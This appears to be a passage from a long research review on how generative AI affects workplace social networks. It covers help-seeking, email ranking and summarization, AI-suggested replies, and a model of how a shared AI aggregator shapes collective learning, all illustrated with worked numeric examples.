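Salomon and colleagues found that developers were more likely to report fewer interruptions if their team had fully built AI into its work (p = 0.03). The regressions were exploratory, according to the study's public dataset (2025), so this result is only suggestive. If it holds up, surveys from the first years of AI use may understate the eventual change.

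There is similar evidence from computing students. Chow and colleagues cite two studies by Irene Hou and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025, which suggest that access to generative AI can reduce how often students seek help from classmates or instructors. This could matter more than the same change in an established team, because students may still be forming ties. In a class where few people know each other, a question about homework may be the first thing two students say to one another.

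Law and Varanasi (2025), in *Generative AI & Changing Work*, reviewed 23 studies covering 18 occupations and found that some people used AI to bypass their peers and subordinates. They looked for studies in which workers had changed how they worked, and left out experiments and mainly quantitative research. The review therefore shows that bypassing happens in many kinds of work, but not how common it is.

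### An experiment with imaginary colleagues

People's accounts of how they have changed can't show what they would have done without AI. Chow and colleagues tested the effect of AI by giving short written scenarios to 248 knowledge workers in the United States who used AI at work at least a few times a week. Each participant imagined preparing part of a presentation due the same day while a colleague worked on another part. In some scenarios the participant had done the task alone, and in others with an AI assistant.

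Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would value, seek and use Sam's feedback. The help-seeking score is the average of these three ratings. Most participants rated ten scenarios, for a total of 2,444 ratings, 1,969 of them for scenarios with AI.

| Task | What the participant had to do | Effect of AI on help-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Propose new products or features | −0.41 |
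| Proofing | Improve a draft about industry trends | −0.26 |
| Assurance | Decide whether their view of a past project was reasonable | −0.17, not distinguishable from zero |
| Search | Find products competitors had recently launched | −0.12, not distinguishable from zero |

On average, AI lowered the help-seeking score by 0.24 points, as if about one participant in four had moved down a step on the scale. A second score, for how willing participants were to involve Sam at all, fell by 0.25.

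Without AI, participants wanted Sam's help with brainstorming almost as much as with assurance, the task where they wanted it most. With AI, they wanted Sam's help with brainstorming only slightly more than with search, the task where they wanted it least. One participant expected better results from AI than from co-workers when looking for "organic ideas". Losing these conversations is unfortunate because a colleague who knows different things can add more to a list of ideas than to a search for facts. People may not want to lose them either, since 77% of workers in a SurveyMonkey study that TechRadar mentions wanted more opportunities to brainstorm with colleagues.

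The scenarios also differed in whether colleagues could see the conversation with the AI. Using AI privately lowered the help-seeking score by 0.31 points compared with using it in a shared workspace. About half of the AI scenarios were private and half shared, so by a rough calculation, private use scored about 0.39 points below working without AI, and shared use only about 0.09 below.

Participants said that a colleague who could see the conversation would already know the background, so they could ask for help "without me having to explain it from scratch". The colleague would also see that they had tried to solve the problem first. This supports putting workplace AI in a shared channel, but in the scenarios the problem was already visible in the shared workspace, so participants never had to decide whether to reveal it. Real employees might avoid the shared workspace because using it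 would reveal their problems. Chow and colleagues also warn that a coworker who joins late may have to read a long exchange with the AI to find out what the question is.

The paper's abstract describes ordinary staff's relationships as more vulnerable than managers', because staff had lower scores. But this comparison used only the scenarios with AI, so the same gap might have existed without AI. Only 21 of the participants were managers.

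The experiment's main limitation is that it measured intentions. Someone who gives Sam's feedback a high rating may still be too busy or embarrassed to ask for it. The scenarios also described Sam as a peer who knew the team's work about as well as the participant did. In the ten-person example, Sam would be one of A's own colleagues rather than B, so the experiment can't show whether people also stop asking someone in another group.

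### Less time on email, but as many replies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, uses company records from 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, which can show what people did rather than what they intended or remember. Starting in September 2023, the firms gave a random half of these workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarizes emails, summarizes video meetings and helps write documents. The researchers followed most of the workers for about six months. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft.

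The average worker with access used Copilot in only 41% of weeks, so the researchers give two estimates. One compares everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't. The other uses the random assignment as an instrumental variable, as the LinkedIn study did, to estimate the effect on people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had access.

| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
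|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Emails read | 157.5 | −7.3 | −21.4 |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1, not distinguishable from zero | −0.2, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hours in scheduled Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1, not distinguishable from zero | +0.2, not distinguishable from zero |

Regular users spent 31% less time on email but replied to about as many conversations. A large decline is unlikely, because even at the lower end of the 95% range, regular use would have reduced the number of conversations they replied to by about 6% and their time in meetings by less than two minutes a week.

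Regular users also gained about four hours a week of "concentration time", defined as any stretch of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email activity. They did not necessarily spend this time alone, since a long talk with a colleague would count.

A worker could reply to as many conversations as before and still lose contacts, for example by answering fourteen a week from teammates and never writing to B again. Before the experiment, Dillon and colleagues counted how many people each worker emailed and how many they met one-to-one, but they report no estimate of how Copilot affected either number. The meeting figures also leave out unscheduled calls and corridor chats, where people ask many of their quick questions.

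Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations for why meetings didn't change. One is that AI makes meetings more useful, so people hold more of them and use up the time they save. A companion report by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, gives the example of extra brainstorming sessions. If so, the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed, but they hardly did.

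The researchers find the other explanation more convincing, that people can change how they handle email on their own but need colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers with more such colleagues showed no clear difference, but even in that half of the sample, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. If contact between colleagues declines mainly once everyone has AI, this experiment couldn't have detected it.

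### The company where employees gained contacts

Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, ran a randomized experiment with 316 employees from 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some employees received an AI assistant loaded with the company's knowledge, and the others worked as usual. After three months, the employees with the assistant had significantly higher centrality in both the collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks.

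*Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, an HCL Review article for managers about the experiment, reports that employees with the assistant gained an average of 7.8 collaboration ties, compared with 1.1 for the others, and 5.2 knowledge ties, compared with 0.8. They approached more colleagues and were approached by more.

The company's specialists worked in technical support, and its generalists in sales. Colleagues sought the specialists' knowledge more than before, while the generalists gained most in the number of projects they handled, about 3.6 more each. HCL Review suggests that AI can take over some of the generalists' routine work of passing on knowledge, but can't easily replace a specialist's expertise. If so, the assistant was doing part of a broker's job. The generalists' contacts also increased, though, so it did not push them out.

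The researchers have proposed different reasons for the increase. In both versions of their abstract, they suggest that the assistant makes people more valuable sources of knowledge. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* adds that the assistant acts as a translator, making collaboration easier. The version marked "Revision 1" replaces the translator explanation with the suggestion that AI frees up time for collaboration. The results are the same in both versions, so they don't seem to favour either explanation. The difference matters for informal brokerage because a translator should be most useful to people with different expertise, who may work in separate groups, while people with more free time could spend it all with their closest colleagues.

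The company's rollout of the assistant may also have created ties. According to HCL Review, the company provided training sessions and regular communication, and senior managers endorsed the project. Employees could have met at the training sessions, and a new tool gives people something to talk about. In the first month of the Copilot experiment, workers with access attended more large meetings, which Dillon and colleagues think were probably training sessions.

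The employees without the assistant gained only 1.1 contacts, so most of the new ties probably connected people who both had it, unless the study counted ties only within each group. A new tie between someone with the assistant and someone without it gives each of them one more contact. If most of the new ties had been of this kind, and the two groups were about the same size, the employees without the assistant would have gained nearly as many contacts as those with it. HCL Review describes network maps that fit this interpretation, with the employees who had the assistant forming a denser core.

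### More ties, but still one bridge

A denser network may be no better connected between its groups. Suppose the two groups of five from the earlier example are less close-knit, so that the people in each group sit around a table and know only their two neighbours within the group. The tie between A and B is still the only one between the groups.

| Network | Ties | Density | Average contacts per person | Ties between the groups | Structural holes |
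|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows their two neighbours | 11 | 0.24 | 2.2 | 1 | 14 |
| Everyone gets to know their whole group | 21 | 0.47 | 4.2 | 1 | 8 |
| One more tie between the groups instead | 12 | 0.27 | 2.4 | 2 | 18 |

The last column counts the pairs of each person's contacts who don't know each other, summed over all ten people. In the second row, everyone has gained two contacts and the network is almost twice as dense, but the groups would still be cut off from each other if A and B lost touch. There are also fewer structural holes for anyone to broker across. Measures of centrality would still show a large improvement. In the third row, two other people, one from each group, have met. The average number of contacts barely changes, but the groups would now stay connected even if A and B lost touch.

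The extra ties within the groups are still useful because close colleagues tell each other more, but much of what people hear through these ties will be information they already have.

The European company may have gained ties of both kinds. Its teams in the experiment averaged seven or eight members, so an employee who gained 7.8 collaborators must have found some outside the team, unless the figure counts a colleague twice when each approached the other. But a tie between two teams isn't necessarily a local bridge, because members of teams that work together often have contacts in common.

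To find out, the researchers would need to count the mutual contacts of each newly connected pair, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did for Engage.

### Why the results differ

The findings may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Suppose an employee completes ten tasks and asks a colleague for help with five of them. With AI, the employee completes fifteen tasks in the same time and asks for help with six, so the share of tasks that lead to a request falls from 50% to 40% even though the number of requests rises. Chow and colleagues would record a decline, because they measured willingness to ask about a single task, while a survey of the employee's contacts might show an increase.

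The two field experiments fit this pattern. At the European company, employees with the assistant handled more projects and gained contacts. In the other experiment, Copilot users showed no detectable increase in completed documents, and their meetings and replies stayed about the same. Two experiments are too few to establish a rule, but researchers could test it by comparing contacts per project.

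The kind of assistant could also matter, since one with access to a company's documents can lead employees to a colleague they didn't know about. Chow and colleagues compared a general assistant with one that could draw on company files and found almost no difference in help-seeking (0.03 points). However, participants already knew Sam and knew he was working on the same presentation, so the assistant couldn't lead them to someone new. Copilot could also search a worker's emails and documents, which makes it harder to attribute the increase at the European company to company knowledge alone.

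Effects may also change over time. Chow and colleagues measured reactions to a scenario within minutes, and the field experiments lasted three months and about six months. Norms about asking for help can take longer to change. When web search became popular, annoyed colleagues began replying to easy questions with a link to *Let Me Google That For You*, and a ChatGPT version now exists. If people come to expect everyone to ask AI first, asking a colleague a simple question will become more embarrassing, even for those who would rather talk to a person.

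Loneliness could lead people who work with AI to talk to their colleagues more. Chow and colleagues cite research by Pok Tang and others in which employees who often worked with AI were lonelier, but also felt a greater need for company and helped their colleagues more. Offering help starts a conversation just as asking for it does, so a study that measures only requests for help would miss some of these conversations.

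AI has also improved a great deal since both field experiments. The European company's assistant used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the Copilot experiment ended in October 2024. When AI made more mistakes, people had more reason to check its answers with a colleague. The developers whom Salomon and colleagues surveyed turned to co-workers mainly for knowledge about their own company, such as how something was done before. An assistant loaded with company records can answer many of these questions. Yet the employees who received one at the European company talked to more people, at least for the first three months.

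## What is lost or added when AI filters, summarizes or drafts messages?

The Copilot experiment counted the emails people read and answered, and those totals could stay the same even if different messages got through. Suppose B, in the other group of the ten-person example, writes to A for the first time in six months. B asks whether A is going to a conference in June, gives some family news, and adds that the pumps in B's department vibrated oddly last winter, probably because of a worn gasket. B doesn't know that A's department has spent a month looking for the cause of the same kind of vibration. Before A reads the email, one AI system may rank it, another may summarize it, and a third may suggest a reply.

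### Why an old acquaintance ranks low

One way to rank email is to predict whether the recipient will reply. The method in *A Content-Based Approach to Email Triage Action Prediction* (2019) turns a new email and the recipient's past emails into lists of numbers and estimates the probability of a reply from how similar they are. If A mostly answers mail about A's own projects, an email about somebody else's pumps resembles little that A has answered.

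The two people's history matters too. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) tried to predict whether a reply would come within 15 minutes, within about three hours, or later. The five most useful predictors were all based on how quickly the same people had replied in the past, and A and B have hardly any such history.

B can therefore get a low score even if A has answered everything B ever sent. As an illustration, suppose a ranker starts from the reply rate for the average sender, newsletters included, and moves away from it as evidence about a particular sender builds up:

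score = (replies + 20 × 0.05) / (messages + 20)

Suppose a message ranker scores senders by how often they get replies. The average reply rate is 5%, and the ranker gives this average the weight of 20 messages, so it adds one reply and 20 messages to each sender's record. A close colleague who got 80 replies to 100 messages scores 81/120, or about 0.68. A sender who got two replies to two messages scores 3/22, or about 0.14. The lower score is reasonable because two replies are little evidence, but the colleague's next message will appear above the other sender's, even if it's only about the parking rota.

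Replies are also a poor measure of a message's value. If A reads about the gasket, fixes the pump and forgets to thank B, B's email will look ignored in the ranker's data. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026) describes inbox features that users can design in conversation with an AI. One of them labels emails "Reply Priority" or "No Reply Needed" and moves purely informational ones down. Useful information that nobody asked for will often get the second label.

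### What Google and Microsoft describe

Current products use language models, which can take account of what a message is about even if its sender is unfamiliar. Gmail's AI Inbox lists suggested to-dos and summarizes "topics to catch up on". According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, it identifies a user's "VIPs" from the people they email often, their contacts list, and relationships it infers from message content. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, it draws only on the inbox's Primary tab and leaves out anything the user has archived or muted. In October, Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that AI Inbox was reaching users of Workspace, Google's service for organizations, but only in English and in the United States.

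Microsoft Outlook has a similar feature that marks emails as high, normal or low priority. Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox* says the rating depends partly on the people on the thread, their job titles and the email's content, and that the feature favors mail that requires action. When Microsoft launched it, a product manager said it also considered "who your manager is or who's on your team", according to MSPoweruser's *Copilot-powered "Prioritize my inbox" on Outlook*. Microsoft says the feature has reached 3.7 million email accounts in more than 2,000 organizations. Outlook's older filters, Clutter and Focused Inbox, learned from how each owner dealt with mail, according to Practical 365's *Prioritize My Inbox Advances the State of the Email Filtering Art* (2025).

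Neither company publishes the weight it gives each factor. But frequent correspondence and membership of the same team are signs of a strong tie, and B has neither with A. B's email might still rank highly because it contains a question about June, and a language model can recognize a question no matter who sent it. If B had sent only the remark about the pumps, A would have nothing to do in response, so there would be less reason to rank the email highly.

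With these features, Outlook still delivers every email, and its low-priority mark is off by default. Users can write rules in ordinary language, and Microsoft's examples include "It's from my manager" and one about a graphics card whose price the user is tracking. A can't write a rule about gaskets before knowing that they matter, but could write one for mail from people outside the department, which requires knowing only where unexpected information tends to come from. It's unclear whether many users would do this, since most people turn on such a feature to see less mail.

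### What summaries leave out

Far more people will see AI summaries than AI rankings. Outlook's ranking feature replaces the first line of each email in the message list with a short summary, and Gmail puts a summary at the top of long threads. Google (2026) began extending thread summaries and AI drafting to all adult Workspace users on 10 November, with both switched on by default.

A good one-line summary of B's email would be "B asks whether you are going to the conference in June." It is accurate and covers the main point, but it omits the gasket. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives a simpler example. Two people ask about booking a train ticket, and a third wants to cancel one and get a refund. The summary reads "Questions about booking train tickets." The paper notes that any method with a single summary per group has this weakness, and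 that allowing a short list of subtopics can reduce it.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarized thousands of opinions that Americans wrote about public questions. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They scored how well the models' summaries captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

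They identified minority opinions in two ways. One was to ask people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans' views. The other was to represent each opinion as a point, with similar opinions close together, and pick out the most isolated tenth.

| How the researchers chose the minority | Gap in score, tariffs | Gap in score, AI and daily life |
|---|---|---|
| People said their own view was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
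| The opinion was unlike others in meaning | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random selection, for comparison | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The gaps are small, but much larger than chance would produce. The two ways of choosing a minority selected mostly different people. Those who thought their view was unusual often held a fairly common one and expressed it hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The isolated opinions included one that tariffs are good for public discussion of race, and one from somebody who used AI to help ferment kombucha.

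Both results matter for weak ties. In Aral and Dhillon's email data, weak ties brought the messages that differed most from the rest of the inbox, and these summaries were worse at representing the opinions that differed most from the others. B also hedged about the gasket, as people often do when talking about somebody else's machine. However, the scores come from a smaller model that the researchers trained on people's ratings, and it agreed with those ratings only moderately (a correlation of about 0.48).

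A summary can also leave out a person. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original. The reconstruction fails if the summary skips a speaker or credits their proposal to someone else.

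The models represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. The two smallest models left many of them out entirely, while GPT-5 showed little of this problem. The models also represented speakers of languages other than English less accurately, even when working from official English translations, and represented left-of-centre parties better than others. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help.

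The usual ways of checking summaries can miss such failures. Cunningham and colleagues made up a three-person debate about spending money on doughnuts and scored four summaries of it with a standard measure of similarity in meaning.

| Summary | Score for the whole debate | Average score per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Two speakers' positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One speaker missing | 0.71 | 0.51 |
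| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When they scored the debate as a whole, leaving out a third of the speakers lowered the score less than accurately rewording what everyone said. A developer who relied on this score could work on improving a summarizer for months without noticing that it leaves out people like B.

Some of the loss is avoidable. Cunningham and colleagues got wider coverage by having the models summarize each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, then combine the results by theme before writing the final summary. This made coverage more even, partly by reducing it for the speakers who had been covered best. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published estimates imply that the accuracy score rises from about 0.17 to 0.26 for a speaker in the middle of a debate, but falls from about 0.46 to 0.38 for the first speaker. The method did not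 remove the differences between languages and parties.

Background also affects how well AI summarizes more personal texts. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined summaries of interviews in which people described the chapters of their lives. The summaries reused a similar share of everyone's wording, but one model preserved the meaning of white men's interviews better than that of Black men's and women's, and another did worst with Black men's. These were small models, and larger ones may do better. Such differences would matter for weak ties, which are more likely than strong ones to connect people from different backgrounds.

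### Three filters in a row

B's remark may have to get past several AI systems to reach the person who can use it. Suppose one system picks the emails for A's daily briefing, a second condenses them, and a third forwards useful items to the rest of A's department. To illustrate with invented numbers, say each system passes on a familiar item with probability 0.9 and an unfamiliar one with probability 0.3.

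| Number of filters | Familiar items that get through | Unfamiliar items that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7% |

A familiar item is three times as likely as an unfamiliar one to pass any one filter, but 27 times as likely to pass all three. If 150 familiar items and 10 unfamiliar ones arrive each week, the department gets about 109 familiar items a week and one unfamiliar item roughly every four weeks.

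The multiplication assumes that the filters work independently. If all three use similar models, an unfamiliar item that passes one will probably pass the next, and the share that arrives could be as high as 30%. Repairing a single filter doesn't help much. Even if the first let everything through, the other two, working independently, would still stop 91% of the unfamiliar items.

Now suppose the department has room for 110 items a week. It fills 100 places with items that passed the filters and the other 10 with items drawn at random from the 60 that the filters left out. Nearly 10 of those 60 are unfamiliar, so the random draw includes about 1.6 unfamiliar items on average. Together with the 0.27 that pass the filters, the department gets about 1.9 unfamiliar items a week, seven times as many as with the filters alone.

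In return, ten items the filters approved lose their places, and most of their replacements are familiar items the filters rejected, often for good reason. Drawing only from unfamiliar senders would be more efficient, since ten places would be enough for almost all of their messages. But some unfamiliar senders are selling things or trying to steal passwords, so their messages would have to go through another filter first.

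### Losing the sender's name

If the tip about the gasket does reach A's department in a digest that doesn't mention B, an engineer there can try replacing the part but can't ask B which gasket it was or how long the repair lasted. Such a question would also have created a second tie between the two groups. A's colleagues also never learn that B knows about pumps, which might have been more useful next year than the tip is now.

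Whether readers contact a summarized item's author depends largely on how easily they can find the author's name. AI Inbox links each item to the original email, so the user can find the sender with one click. Suppose 100 people read a useful item, and 20 of them would write to its author if they saw the name beside it. If only 25 open the original, and they are no more likely than the rest to want to write, 5 will write. If the 25 include all 20 who would have written, all 20 still will. The actual number is probably in between, because people who want to know more are also more likely to click. When a digest has neither a name nor a link, anyone who wants to contact the author has to ask around to find out who it is.

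Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SoulSeek*, studied how people use information about a source. In workshops, ten regular users of the Chinese platform RedNote said they wanted AI search to consider cues such as an author's profile and other readers' comments. The team built a search tool that did so and compared it with one that didn't. People found the results with these cues more useful and trustworthy, and reflected more on their own searching. These results concern how people judge information and don't show whether anyone went on to contact an author.

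If readers tend to skip ideas from junior staff or from a department they look down on, removing names from a summary could give those ideas a fairer hearing. Putting the name below the idea would keep some of this advantage while still letting readers find the author.

### Letting AI suggest the reply

Google's *Smart Reply* (2016) chose its suggestions from a fixed set of responses. Gmail's current suggestions draw on the conversation and imitate the user's style. For B's email, Gmail might suggest "Yes, I'll be there! Hope the family is well." Sending that with one click maintains the tie if A would otherwise have put off replying until it was too late. But if A would otherwise have read the email properly and asked about the pumps, the one-click reply ends the conversation before A and B discuss them.

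In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) tested whether suggested messages change who talks to whom. Their experiment was preregistered, meaning that they published their plan beforehand. The main part involved 557 people in 60 online sessions. In each session, participants split into chat groups of three or four to discuss a political topic on which their opinions varied widely. They talked for four rounds of three minutes, and after each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one.

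In a third of the sessions, participants wrote without help. In another third, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages that matched the participant's own view, following instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In the rest, the suggestions were also based on the other members' views and were meant to find common ground. Participants could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

The researchers used a correlation called assortativity to measure how far people sorted themselves by opinion. It is 1 if people share a group only with those who hold the same view, and around 0 if groups form at random.

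| Change per round, compared with no AI | Suggestions matching the user's view | Suggestions that included the group's views |
|---|---|---|
| Assortativity | −0.010, not distinguishable from zero | −0.056 |
| Distance in opinion between groups | +0.184 | −0.060, not distinguishable from zero |
| Conversation partners per person | +0.185 | −0.031, not distinguishable from zero |

AI suggestions that included the group's views led to more mixed groups. Suggestions that matched only the user's view had no detectable effect on assortativity, the tendency of people to group with similar others, but opinions in different groups moved apart nearly three times as fast as they did without AI. People in those sessions also gained more conversation partners, so a researcher who counted only ties would have recorded an improvement.

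Participants didn't change groups more often with AI, and only about 6% ever changed their stated opinion, so the difference came from which groups they chose. Huq and colleagues think tone explains it. Without AI, people wrote less positively when they disagreed more with the rest of their group. This decline nearly disappeared with the suggestions that included everyone's views, and groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more varied afterwards. The researchers didn't randomly assign tone, though, so other differences between the groups could explain that last pattern.

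Participants sent 96% of the AI suggestions they used without editing them. Those who relied on AI most also sent the most messages, so its style could dominate a conversation even when many people in it hardly used AI.

In May 2026, Huq and colleagues ran 20 more sessions in which 154 people saw a permanent instruction to acknowledge others' points and be cooperative, but got no suggested messages. Their messages became slightly more positive, but assortativity didn't fall. Perhaps people agree with such advice but find it hard to follow during an argument. This comparison is weaker than the others because the sessions ran nine months later and were not part of the original random assignment.

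The experiment is encouraging about what designers can do, but its conditions differ from those of A and B. It measured variety of opinion among strangers, who can disagree about immigration while knowing all the same facts. Sharing a chat room for three minutes counted as a tie. Participants could also leave a group without consequences, unlike people in an office. And few email assistants are instructed to be divisive, so an ordinary one might have milder effects than the suggestions that matched the user's view.

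To help someone write a message that takes account of the recipient, an AI assistant would have to infer what the recipient thinks and needs, and the recipient may never have agreed to that.

### Compared with a crowded inbox

A might have missed the gasket without any AI. In Dillon and colleagues' early report on the Copilot experiment, employees without the assistant read 164 emails a week, spent about a minute on each, and replied to 13.5 conversations, or about one for every twelve emails. Many emails need no answer, though, and several can belong to the same conversation. A minute is enough to read B's email, but someone with 163 others to read that week may well skim the second half.

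People also rank mail in their own ways. *Stationary Algorithmic Balancing For Dynamic Email Re-Ranking Problem* (2023) mentions studies in which the decision to reply depended on differences between people, the email's content and its attachments. A tired reader who opens only mail from familiar names also filters, possibly more strictly than Microsoft's filter does. In the three-filter illustration, having 2.7% of unfamiliar items reach the department is a loss only if more would have reached it otherwise. If A had never forwarded anything to colleagues, it would be a gain.

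The studies of summaries can't settle what is lost or added, because they compare AI summaries with the complete originals rather than with what a busy person takes in. Hardly anyone reads a full parliamentary debate, so most citizens still learn more about the speakers in the middle from a summary that represents those speakers poorly than they would have learned on their own.

The best available evidence on real inboxes comes from the Copilot experiment. Employees with access read fewer emails (9 fewer a week in the early report) but answered about as many conversations, and they replied about 18 minutes sooner on average. Dillon and colleagues conclude that the assistant helped people sort their mail rather than ignore it. Employees may have given some of the attention they saved to colleagues, since those with access read 6% more of the Word documents that others were writing, and regular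 users read 14% more. But people seldom read such documents, so even for regular users the increase is about one document every three months.

A lost nothing if the nine unread emails only repeated news A already had from their own department, but they could have included the only email B sent that year. The researchers couldn't see what any email said, and they don't report results by how well the sender and recipient knew each other. Such a breakdown would need only records of who had written to whom over the previous year, which would show whether the unread emails came mainly from close colleagues or from people like B.

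## What happens to collective learning when many people consult the same AI?

If a filter hides B's email, A's department misses one tip. But when thousands of people ask the same AI, a bias in what it has learned affects all of them at once, and the AI may later learn from the beliefs it changed. In economists' early models of this process, a shared AI can help people pool what they know or leave them worse informed than before, depending on whose views it learns from, how quickly it updates, and how much effort people still make to find things out for themselves.

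### Learning by averaging

These models build on one that the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to:

p_i(t+1) = Σ_j T_ij p_j(t)

Here p_i(t) is person i's belief in round t, and T_ij is the weight i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1. If everybody can influence everybody else at least indirectly, beliefs normally converge on a single value, the consensus.

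Suppose engineers in two departments measure pressure drift in their company's pumps. Three quarters of the engineers work in the larger department, where the readings average 0. The smaller department's readings average 1. If all readings are equally reliable, the best estimate is the average of all of them, 0.25. But the engineers mostly talk to their own department. Those in the larger department give their own department's view a weight of 0.95 and the other's 0.05, while those in the smaller department give their own 0.75 and the other's 0.25.

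After one round, the majority believes 0.05 and the minority 0.75. After two, they believe 0.085 and 0.575, and they eventually agree on 0.167. The best estimate is 0.25, so the consensus is too low by 0.083, a distance called the learning gap. The gap arises because the minority gives the majority five times as much weight as it gets back, so the majority has five sixths of the influence although it took only three quarters of the readings.

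The engineers go wrong because they treat redundant information as new, so readings that circulate within a large, close-knit group count again and again.

### Adding an AI that learns from everyone

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, added an AI aggregator to this model, meaning one system that learns from many people's beliefs and feeds a combined answer back to them. In each round, the AI's answer a and people's beliefs change as follows:

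a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ_i α_i p_i(t)

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t)

The training weight α_i measures how much person i's beliefs count in the AI's training data. A group may get a high weight because it writes more online or because platforms show its posts more often. The reliance β_i is the weight that person i gives to the AI's answer. The refresh parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its old answer that the AI keeps each round, so the AI updates faster when ρ is low. The AI's first answer is the weighted average of people's original beliefs.

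Suppose every engineer gives the AI a weight of 0.2, and ρ is 0.5. The paper's formula for the final consensus then gives these results:

| Majority's share of the training weight | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| 75% | 0.209 | 0.041 |
| 50% | 0.338 | 0.088 |

In this example, the AI helps when the majority's share is between about 51% and 83%. At 90%, it adds to the influence of a department that already had too much, and at 50% it overcorrects and does slightly more harm than good.

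Even a share of 75%, which matches the size of the majority, doesn't eliminate the gap. The AI starts with the right answer, 0.25, because it first learns from the original readings. But it then learns from the engineers' beliefs after they have talked to each other, and those beliefs give too much weight to the majority's readings. The AI's answer drifts downwards, and it passes the error back to the engineers.

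### Fast updating and uneven use

The people who train an AI can't know exactly how much each group will rely on it. The next table keeps the majority's training share at 75% but varies who uses the AI and how quickly it updates.

| Reliance on the AI | Consensus with fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Consensus with slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone 0.2 | 0.204 | 0.231 |
| Majority 0.05, minority 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.184 |
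| Majority 0.8, minority 0.05 | 0.317 | 0.268 |

In the second row, the minority adopts the AI's answer so readily that its beliefs soon stop reflecting its own readings. A fast-updating AI then learns almost entirely from the majority, and the consensus is worse than it would be without AI. A slow-updating AI stays closer to the answer it formed from the original readings, and it improves on 0.167 in all three rows.

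Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They look for training weights that would improve learning at every degree of segregation within a certain range, however much each group relies on the AI. If ρ is below a threshold, so that the AI updates quickly, there are essentially no such weights. If ρ is above it, a range of weights works. The proof applies to strongly segregated populations. When the majority is three times the size of the minority, the range of segregation must start where people are more than six times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, and extend to more than sixty times.

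Slow updating isn't always better. If the majority gets 90% of the training weight and everyone's reliance is 0.2, the consensus is 0.115 with slow updating and 0.137 with fast updating, because the slow AI is slower to correct a bad first answer. More importantly, nobody in the model takes new readings after the start, so being out of date doesn't put an AI at a disadvantage, but it would in a company where the pumps keep changing.

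Giving the minority extra training weight isn't a reliable solution either. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when people rely only a little on the AI, training weights that favour the minority improve learning only at intermediate levels of segregation. If the groups mix well, the extra weight overcorrects, and if they hardly mix, the majority has too little contact with the minority to balance it. Too much weight on the majority always does harm in their model. When the majority is three times the size of the minority, giving it more than 90% of the training weight makes learning worse, and the harm grows as the groups become more segregated.

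### One AI or several local ones

So far, both departments have had equally good information about the same topic. Now suppose the majority has first-hand readings only about pumps, and the minority only about valves. The correct value is 1 for both topics, and people without readings on a topic start at 0. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a global AI, which uses the same training weights for every topic, with local aggregators, each of which learns about one topic from the group with first-hand readings on it. They require each group to rely more on the aggregator for its own topic than the other group does.

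The figures below again use ρ = 0.5. Everyone's reliance on the global AI is 0.2. Each department gives a weight of 0.2 to the local AI for its own topic and 0.1 to the other local AI.

| | Consensus on pumps | Consensus on valves |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| One global AI, 75% of training weight on the majority | 0.791 | 0.209 |
| Two local AIs | 0.908 | 0.489 |

With the global AI, the two results always add up to 1, as they do without AI. If it gives more weight to the minority, its answer about valves improves and its answer about pumps gets worse by the same amount. The local AIs avoid this trade-off. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator, and that replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

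The local aggregators need not be AI systems, and the paper's examples include newspapers and professional bodies. Each must learn from people who know the subject, so someone has to find out who those people are. The result also depends on the assumption that a global AI can't change its training weights from topic to topic. A large language model might well learn to give more weight to valve specialists on questions about valves, and a single system would then work more like a set of local ones.

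### How better advice can shrink public knowledge

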